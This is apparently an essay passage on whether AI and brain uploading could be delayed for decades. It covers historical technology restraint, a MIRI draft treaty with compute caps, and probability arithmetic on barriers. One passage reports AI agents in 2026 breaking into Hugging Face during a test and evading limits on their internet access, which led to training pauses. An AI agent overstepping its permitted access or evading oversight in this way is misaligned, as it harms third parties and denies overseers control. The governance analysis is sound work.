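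The opposing view is that uploading needs only narrow AI, much of which already exists. Software that traces neurons doesn't have to understand physics or plan a research programme, so it could keep improving without the ideas that LeCun thinks AI lacks. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and its funding is probably only tens of millions of dollars a year. If AI stalled, investors looking for another way to produce intelligence could multiply that funding many times over. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new effort to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though questions remain about whether it is feasible or useful.

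More money would pay for microscopes, repeated experiments, and several teams to test different ideas about which details of the brain matter. It would do less to speed up work that has to happen in order, from flies to mice to people. Slower progress in chips would also delay uploading, as Gwern argued.

How well uploading protects against a long delay still depends on when it arrives. If a software problem delayed AI from 2045 to 2075, a capable upload in the late 2040s that was cheap enough to copy widely would limit the delay to a few years. An upload in the 2090s, at the later end of Schons's range, would come too late to shorten it.

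## Deliberate restraint

People could also deliberately hold back AI or uploading. To delay the surge by decades, they would have to stop everyone able to do the work, and the decision would have to outlast the governments that made it. Vinge thought competition made this hopeless, but governments and scientists have deliberately held back several other technologies, a few of them for about thirty years or longer.

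### Earlier attempts

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then chose to return to the sword. He wrote that the Tokugawa rulers confined most gunmaking to one town from 1607 and required their approval for each order, and that guns had almost vanished from warfare by the time American warships arrived in 1853. The historian Conrad Totman replied that Japan had hardly any warfare in this period. The civil wars had ended, no foreign army threatened, and nobody needed better weapons. The historian David Howell has described how farmers kept using guns against boar and deer. So Japan never gave up guns, but it largely stopped improving them for more than two centuries, and started again within a few years once a foreign threat appeared.

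The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and doubted that germs would be much use in battle. A convention that took effect in 1975 bans developing or keeping such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

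Scientists themselves organised the best-known pause in research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created a dangerous microbe. Researchers complied. Seven months later, in February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules.

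Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. In 1997, Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning to produce a child, although the United States has no federal law against it. In nearly thirty years, nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a baby. But few people want to, and the method is dangerous. When Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method as Dolly in 2018, they had put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants.

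Prohibitions on creating babies from gene-edited embryos already hold back the genetic route to the surge. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on the matter prohibited it. The scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited twin girls as embryos to resist HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Nobody else has announced such a birth. Even so, in 2025 an American company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study how to edit embryos safely.

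In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, most states promised not to acquire these weapons and let inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. South Africa dismantled its six bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty let five states keep and improve their weapons, so the strongest powers gave up very little.

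In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites, but both kept many other missiles that could reach the same targets. The treaty was in force for 31 years, until the United States accused Russia of breaking it and withdrew in 2019.

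### Why some attempts lasted

The table gives a rough judgement of four conditions that might make restraint last.

| Case | Little to gain | Easy to detect | Few able to do it | Moral revulsion | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Yes | Partly | Yes | Disputed | More than 200 years, in part |
| Biological weapons | Mostly | No | No | Yes | Since 1975, with a huge secret violation |
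| Recombinant DNA | No | Partly | Yes | No | 7 months |
| Human cloning | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Nearly 30 years |
| Embryo editing | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | One known breach |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Since 1970, with a few exceptions |
| Medium-range missiles | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | 31 years |
| AI | No | Partly | Only at the frontier | No | – |

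Most lasting cases of restraint involved something that the people holding back did not badly want. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. A bomb requires large plants and rare materials, which inspectors and satellites can find. The United States also promised to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs. Revulsion helped keep cloning and germ warfare rare, but it did not stop the Soviet germ weapons programme.

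Cases where people gave up something valuable are more relevant to AI. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back over concerns about harm to others. It has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

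Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. According to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the idea dates from 1974, but scientists treated research on it as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Two years later, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. A small scientific community had held back the field for about thirty years, apparently without a law.

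Challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. An ethics board takes the blame if a volunteer dies and gets little credit if a vaccine arrives early, so it tends to reject such trials. An AI regulator with the same incentives would probably also lean towards delay.

AI Impacts raises the important doubt that nobody may have been able to collect the gains in these cases. A drug company could not have charged the world for ending the pandemic a month sooner, but AI companies charge for each improvement, so they have a much stronger reason to continue.

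Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has drawn up a longer list of about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper study. He argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is because unbuilt technologies leave few traces. For example, most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered ended without a bomb. In England, inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned the machines.

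Maas's list probably also includes technologies that people dropped because they did not work well enough. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to people seeing petrol cars as more masculine, but a battery of the time held far less energy than a tank of petrol. He doubts that AI resembles the successful cases. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed decades of work before it made any money, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it.

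Uploading fits that description much better than AI does. It has few researchers and no intermediate products to sell, and many people would find destroying a brain to scan it repellent. A taboo like the one on geoengineering could plausibly last for decades in such a small field. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work for AI, because so many researchers have already built their careers in the field.

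### What a long restraint on AI would need

A deliberate delay of decades would require every capable country to take part. If one group stops, the frontier of AI stands still only until the next group catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States would gain about six months by stopping alone. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably reach today's frontier in a couple of years.

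The parties would also need to check on one another. AI Impacts points out that a half-built nuclear reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. Controlling the chips would help a great deal, because so few factories make the advanced ones. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and then check what people use them for.

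A fixed limit on computing power would not work for long, because algorithms keep improving. To keep AI's abilities at the same level, the limit after t years has to be

limit = C/aᵗ

where C is the limit at the start and a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose 10²⁴ FLOP is a safe limit today. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the limit has to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years and 2 × 10¹⁹ after ten. A good gaming computer can perform something like 10²¹ operations in a year. After about six years, governments would have to monitor home computers, even if hardware had not improved at all.

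If a ban on research slowed the gains to 10% a year, the same point would be more than seventy years away. Restraint lasting decades therefore depends on stopping research as well as large training runs. Research is much harder to detect because people can do some of it with a notebook or a laptop.

Lasting political support may be the hardest condition to meet. Over thirty years the United States would hold seven or eight presidential elections, and any new president could withdraw, as one did from the missile treaty. Each year without a disaster might also convince more voters that the danger had been exaggerated.

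### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligent AI would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft is one of the most detailed plans for a long halt. An earlier plan, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

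Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition and invite other countries to join in return for security and access to permitted AI. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably took, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. By a rough calculation, that many chips would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. People could keep using existing AI systems.

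The plan would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the rules, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. If a country kept breaking the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its projects by other means. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until researchers have a several-year record of solving safety problems, which could take decades.

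Although the plan is about AI, its limits on chips would also delay uploading. An upload would need thousands of chips, so nobody could run one without the coalition's knowledge.

The most obvious objection is that governments do not want such a treaty, and Scher and colleagues agree that they don't. They propose starting with small steps that build trust, and expect leaders to go further once they understand the danger. That may happen, but the technical work cannot show that it will.

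A second objection is that a state could cheat. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, few enough to keep track of. But the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees for about fifteen years. A secret AI project would be easier to find if it needed huge numbers of chips and a power station, but it would need fewer chips and less power as algorithms improved.

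Countries could also leave the treaty openly. Because the plan lets data centres keep running, a country that withdrew might build superintelligence before others could react. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time it would need to a decade or more, but countries would have to give up far more to join. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version as a compromise.

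Some critics fear that a treaty with this much surveillance would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without such a treaty, a handful of people could control superintelligence, which would concentrate power even more. That reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon.

People who accept the danger may still think that a pause of decades is unnecessary, because a few years might be enough if AI systems could do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues concede that even five years could reduce the risk a lot, but they doubt that anyone could trust early systems with this research. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a related criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. The case for a treaty requires that superintelligence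 would be catastrophic, that a treaty is the best way to prevent it, and that governments must act now, but the book argues much less fully for the last two claims than for the first.

Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a plan that more than two dozen researchers suggested in October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train new AI models and make only chips that run existing ones. The pause would last perhaps ten years. It would be easier to verify than a ban on research because inspectors could check a few factories, but chips already in use could keep training models until they wore out.

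Few people want a permanent halt. An online writer, H.F., once argued that the world should never build general AI or upload human minds. By January 2024, H.F. no longer thought this goal was realistic and doubted that even a long pause was feasible.

### The pauses of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modeled on the 1987 missile treaty. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and thought the company wanted to keep going at full speed. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated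 AI research in the future, but they did not ask for a pause.

In the same month, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused more of its work in September after an agent evaded limits on its internet access. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and reports that OpenAI halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September.

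Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down, though he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. He wanted outside evaluators placed in each company first, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an understanding with authoritarian states.

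*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes the obstacles to slowing down as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

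Governments then agreed to much less than Amodei had asked for. On 25 September, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

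On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called this a substantial concession, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The company's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose by almost 16% that day, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost it much.

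*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published with the announcement, set out principles for a law on advanced AI. One is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before developers may use a much more capable model to help improve its successors. Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build AI safely.

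In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that his group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers and their AI systems would continue other work in the meantime. The proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China.

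Even the commitment to outside evaluators has proved hard to keep. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have let evaluators in but given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. An international treaty would require rival governments to let each other's inspectors see much more.

### Weeks, years and decades

The table sets the pauses of 2026 beside the longer ones that people have proposed or considered.

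| Measure | Status | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in part of its training, August 2026 | Completed | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's training delay | Announced in November 2026 | At least 6 weeks |
| Waiting period for new models | Proposed | 2 to 5 months of delay (Lifland) |
| United States stops alone | Hypothetical | About 6 months (Scher and colleagues) |
| Industry-wide pacing | Proposed | 1 to 2 years (Amodei) |
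| Only the United States and China stop | Hypothetical | About 2 years (Scher and colleagues) |
| Chips that cannot train models | Proposed | About 10 years (Nautilus) |
| MIRI's treaty | Proposed | Possibly decades |

A thirty-year delay would be 260 times as long as Anthropic's. The companies have shown they will slow down somewhat when their systems misbehave, but they stopped only part of their work, and none could stop for much longer than its lead without falling behind. Even if Amodei's plan succeeded completely, it would delay the surge by only a year or two.

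No government has yet tried to stop AI development, so these pauses are little evidence of what governments could do. A serious accident could lead some to try. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and Germany decided to close its reactors after that disaster in 2011. But France and China kept theirs, and one country that kept developing AI could end everyone else's restraint. A deliberate delay of decades is therefore possible but unlikely for AI, at least while its developers expect large profits and their governments fear falling behind. Such a delay is much more plausible for uploading, because a few funding agencies and ethics boards could cause it without a treaty.

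## Whether the barriers are independent

A delay of decades requires something to hold up every route at once. The chance of that depends on how likely each barrier is to last and on whether the barriers tend to last together.

Two barriers are independent if a delay from one does not change the chance of a delay from the other. Imagine 100 possible futures. In 30 of them a missing idea holds up AI for thirty years, and in 30, not necessarily the same 30, a problem with brain scanning holds up uploading for thirty years. If the barriers are independent, the scanning problem occurs in 30% of the futures where AI is late, so both routes are late in nine futures out of 100. Both would be late in 30 futures if the two problems always occurred together, and in none if they never did.

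These percentages are invented, as are all others in this section without a named source. The example also assumes that AI and uploading would otherwise be ready at about the same time.

### Several barriers on each route

A single barrier is enough to hold up a route, so each extra barrier makes the route more likely to be late. If a route has n independent barriers and each has a chance p of lasting thirty years, then

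chance that the route is late = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If three independent barriers each have a 30% chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If AI and uploading each face three such barriers, the chance that both are late is 66% of 66%, or about 43%. A long delay can therefore be fairly likely even though each barrier would probably fail in time. Adding a third route that also faces three barriers would lower the chance that all the routes are late to about 28%.

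A barrier shared by both routes that has a 30% chance of lasting gives a 30% chance of a long delay. If each route instead has its own independent barrier with the same 30% chance, the chance of a long delay is only 9%, because both barriers must last. With all three barriers, the chance is about 36%, because the two separate barriers matter only in the 70% of cases where the shared one fails.

People often say that barriers are correlated, meaning that they tend to last or fail together. Whether this makes a long delay more likely depends on which barriers are correlated. The table gives the chance of a thirty-year delay with three barriers on each of two routes, at 30% each.

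| | Barriers on the same route are independent | Barriers on the same route last or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| The two routes are independent | 43% | 9% |
| The two routes have the same barriers | 66% | 30% |

A long delay is more likely if uploading tends to fail in the same futures as AI. But correlation among the problems within a single route makes a long delay less likely. If AI's three problems usually occur together, more futures have none of them, and in the others AI researchers work on all three at the same time.

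### How long a barrier lasts

A barrier may look strong today and still have little chance of lasting thirty years. If it has the same chance h of failing every year, the chance that it lasts t years is

(1 − h)ᵗ

| Chance of failing each year | One barrier lasts 30 years | Two independent barriers both last 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 21% | 5% |
| 2% | 55% | 30% |
| 1% | 74% | 55% |

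A barrier with a 5% chance of failing each year will probably fail within fourteen years. To have an even chance of lasting thirty years, its yearly chance of failing would have to be about 2.3%.

Deliberate restraint has an extra weakness, because it needs several governments to keep cooperating. Suppose three countries sign a treaty that ends if any of them leaves, and each has a 2% chance of leaving in any year. If their decisions are independent, the treaty has a 16% chance of lasting thirty years, compared with 55% for a rule that depends on one country. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because a country that suspects another of preparing to leave has a reason to leave first.

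Nobody knows the true yearly chance that any of these barriers will fall, and that uncertainty makes long delays more likely than the average yearly chance would suggest. Suppose AI lacks an idea, and researchers are equally likely to have a 2% or a 10% chance of finding it each year. The chance that they still lack it after thirty years is 55% in the first case and 4% in the second, which averages to about 29%, most of it from the first case. Using the average yearly chance of 6% would give only 16%. If fifteen years pass without success, the probability that the yearly chance is 2% rises from 50% to 78%.

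The same uncertainty can connect barriers that have no effect on each other. Suppose scanning also has a yearly chance of 2% or 10%, and the true figure for each barrier depends on the same unknown, such as how generously investors will fund long-term research. The chance that both barriers last thirty years is then 15%, compared with 9% if the two figures were unrelated.

### Ten conditions for AI by 2043

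In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders applied this kind of arithmetic to AI alone in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions for it and estimated the chance of each being met by 2043, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

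| Condition | Their estimate | The record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Very fast progress, but open-ended research remains a weakness |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Rapid gains where a computer can check the answers |
| AI costs under $25 an hour to do one person's work | 16% | Chips and algorithms have both become more efficient |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | Housework still defeats most robots |
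| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | Growth has been very fast, and power is getting scarce |
| Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% | No government limits the pace of development |
| AI itself does not cause too long a delay | 90% | Accidents have led to pauses of weeks |
| War does not | 70% | Taiwan's chip factories are still running |
| A pandemic does not | 90% | None has held back AI |
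| An economic depression does not | 95% | Investment has grown rapidly |

The product of the ten estimates is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 41% for 2100, so they thought lack of time was a large part of the problem.

Their lowest estimate, 16% for running costs, now looks too pessimistic. They thought that better software and hardware together would have to improve efficiency about 100,000-fold. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, and a common estimate for algorithms is a threefold improvement each year. At that combined rate, a 100,000-fold improvement takes eight or nine years from 2023. With the lowest estimate for algorithms, 1.5-fold a year, it takes about seventeen, which is still before 2043. The algorithm figures come from training models rather than running them, and either trend could slow down, but 16% is still hard to defend.

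It is less clear how the condition about learning has held up. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could practise physical skills quickly, because a robot has to wait for the real world to respond. Their main example was self-driving cars, which LeCun also cites. Recent gains in mathematics and programming do not resolve this doubt, because a computer can check millions of attempted proofs without anyone having to move an object.

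Three years without disruption also provide little evidence about the risks that might interrupt development. If a 30% risk of a disruptive war is spread evenly over twenty years, avoiding one for the first three raises the chance of avoiding one for the full twenty only from 70% to 74%.

Changing the estimates one at a time makes little difference to the total. Raising the chance of low running costs from 16% to 60% increases the total from 0.4% to 1.5%. Raising all five technical conditions to 80% brings it to 12%. If all five were certain, the total would be 38%, the product of the other five estimates.

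That ceiling depends on when the technology arrives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that no war or depression would push AI past 2043, not the chance of avoiding such events altogether. They expected AI to arrive near the deadline if it arrived at all, so even a short interruption could make it miss. If the technology were on course to be ready in 2033, a war that delayed it by five years would still leave five to spare. Faster technical progress should therefore raise the last five estimates as well as the first five.

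Gains on some conditions can also make up for shortfalls on others. If AI costs a tenth of the target to run, a tenth as many chips can do the same work. Suppose efficiency and chip production are each equally likely to rise 10-fold, 100-fold or 1,000-fold. The chance that both rise at least 100-fold is 44%. If the requirement is instead a combined gain of at least 10,000-fold, the chance is 67%, because a large gain in one can offset a small gain in the other.

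The paper also estimates the chance of a more demanding event than the start of a surge. AI that greatly sped up research could start a surge before robots could clean hotel rooms cheaply, and might then help design better robots. So the 0.4% estimate is not the chance of a surge by 2043. The paper's most useful lesson about a long delay is that a project with many requirements can be late even when no single requirement looks hopeless.

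### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks people should not make estimates this way at all. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a reasonable-sounding probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. The same method would make many things that actually happened look almost impossible.

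His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, which the reference entry *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* describes. In August 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, which made his overall chance less than 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures would then have given Trump a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. Trump won the nomination that July.

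Yudkowsky identifies three errors. The first is to estimate the probability of later stages without considering what success at the earlier ones would reveal. For example, a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start. The second is to overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. The third is to give middling probabilities to nearly certain stages, which lets a sceptic make anything look unlikely by adding stages.

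Another of Yudkowsky's examples was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman defended the estimate in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). He had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages. He had also considered other paths, but found them so unlikely that they hardly affected the total. He denied having a motive to invent obstacles, because he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

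Kaufman accepted that it is hard to fully imagine how one's beliefs would change after a string of surprising successes, but he argued that estimating in stages helps people notice obstacles they would otherwise forget. Businesses successfully predict sales the same way, by estimating what share of customers will get through each step of a purchase. That comparison is only partly convincing, because a shop can check its estimates against thousands of customers, while a surge would happen once.

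Psychology gives some support to Kaufman's side. In a 1974 passage reprinted on fs.blog, Daniel Kahneman says people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. They start from the probability of a single event and adjust it too little. In one experiment from that period, people preferred betting on seven successes in a row, each with a 90% chance, to betting on a single event with a 50% chance. The chance of all seven successes is only 48%.

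Both mistakes affect judgements about a long delay. If a route has three barriers, each with a 30% chance of lasting, the chance that at least one lasts is 66%, but readers will probably guess lower. They will probably then overestimate the chance that both routes will be late.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided the first error Yudkowsky described, at least in form. They agreed that their conditions are strongly correlated, and said their 46% estimate for chips and power would have been far lower if they had not assumed that the earlier conditions were met. They also rejected the charge that the method is a trick. They argued that most of their ten estimates are moderate, and that anyone who wants a total above 10% has to be very confident that nearly all the conditions will be met. Ten equal probabilities must each be about 79% to multiply to 10%, while ten of about 58% give the paper's total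 of 0.4%.

That answer does not deal with the second error. A condition belongs in the multiplication only if AI cannot arrive without it, and a war or a chip shortage usually delays AI without making it impossible. It is better to estimate how many years each problem would add and how many years there are to spare.

People who predict a long delay can make the opposite mistake. If someone lists ten independent barriers on each route at 30% each, the chance that both routes are late rises to 94%. But several of the ten, such as "unreliable software", "poor judgment" and "no understanding of the physical world", may be different names for the same problem and might all disappear with one discovery.

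### How one barrier affects another

One technology's failure can hold back others. In Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, disappointing software ends the demand for better chips, which uploading also needs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a missing idea delays AI by thirty years, and a 70% chance that such a delay causes a long slump in chip development, which delays uploading too. Suppose also that uploading has a 30% chance of being delayed by a separate barrier. The chance that both AI and uploading are late is then about 24%, compared with 9% if AI's failure had no effect on chips.

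A delay also gives other things more time to go wrong. Vinge warned that without a surge, the world might return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, made worse by environmental problems. If the yearly chance of a war large enough to stop technical progress is 1%, the chance of one during a thirty-year delay is 26%, and such a war would lengthen the delay.

Some effects work in the other direction. Vinge quotes a joke called Edelson's Law, that the number of important insights nobody is having grows exponentially. He took it to mean that discoveries arrive faster than people can absorb them. If progress slowed, researchers might have time to catch up and find what they had missed. He also imagined programmers rewriting a century of bad software, though he clearly doubted that they would. A stall in AI would also free talented people and money, and some of both might go to uploading. If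 that lowered the chance of a thirty-year barrier to uploading from 30% to 15%, the chance that both routes were late would fall from 9% to 4.5%.

Success can also remove barriers. AI already helps engineers design chips and run data centres more efficiently. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a scheduling method that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. That is a small gain, but a system that could shorten chip design by a year would help every later AI project. Better AI would also make tracing neurons much cheaper.

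Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that such help would clear the remaining barriers quickly. They expected the first very capable systems to be expensive and much better at some tasks than at others. Such a system might design a chip factory in a week, but builders would still need years to construct it. Their main disagreement with people who expect transformative AI soon is probably over how much AI can speed up the rest of the work. Success at the first few conditions makes the later ones nearly certain if AI helps a great deal, but each condition remains an obstacle if it helps little.

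These effects tend to make the surge come either soon or very late, because success makes further success easier and failure makes further failure more likely. A calculation that treats the barriers as independent therefore assigns too much probability to moderate delays.

### Barriers that only look separate

Two barriers can have a common cause even when they involve different experts, laws and factories. Nuclear reactors and supersonic airliners shared almost no engineering and had different regulators, but the 1973 oil shock reduced demand for both. Someone in 1970 would therefore have been wrong to treat their prospects as independent.

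One way to test whether two barriers are independent is to ask whether learning that one will last until 2075 would make the other seem more likely to last. The table applies this test to several pairs, with a rough judgement in the last column.

| Barrier to AI | Other barrier | Possible connection | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing idea | A large volcanic eruption that ruins harvests | None | Almost completely |
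| Missing idea | Difficulty staining the right proteins in brain tissue | Funding, and AI tools for reading scans | Mostly |
| Missing idea | Ignorance of how synapses learn | Solving one might help solve the other | Partly |
| Legal ban | Taboo on uploading | Public fear of minds in machines | Hardly |
| Shortage of chips | Shortage of chips for uploads | The same factories | No |

The eruption comes closest to being independent, since nothing that programmers discover can affect a volcano. But a disaster on that scale would delay both AI and uploading, so it is another way for the surge to be late, and its independence from the missing idea offers no protection.

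The missing idea and the staining problem are the best real example of independent barriers on separate routes. The first is a problem for computer scientists and the second for chemists, and neither group needs the other's results. The main connection is that the chemists would lose AI's help if AI stalled, which makes the two barriers somewhat more likely to last together than if they were fully independent.

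The problem of how synapses learn is less separate from AI, because a discovery about how brains learn from a few examples might supply the idea that AI lacks. If learning in brains remained poorly understood for another thirty years, AI researchers would lack one possible source of help.

Uploading would not be a strong safeguard even if the two routes were completely independent, because in Sandberg's model it has about a 60% chance of not being ready by 2064. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of arriving in 2045 and a 30% chance of being delayed until 2075. If the routes are independent, the chance that neither is ready by 2064 is 60% of 30%, or 18%. If a delay in AI halved the chance of uploading being ready by then, the figure would rise to 24%. It could never exceed 30%, the chance that AI is late. Changing that chance from 30% to 10% would matter more than any finding about how closely the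 two routes are connected.
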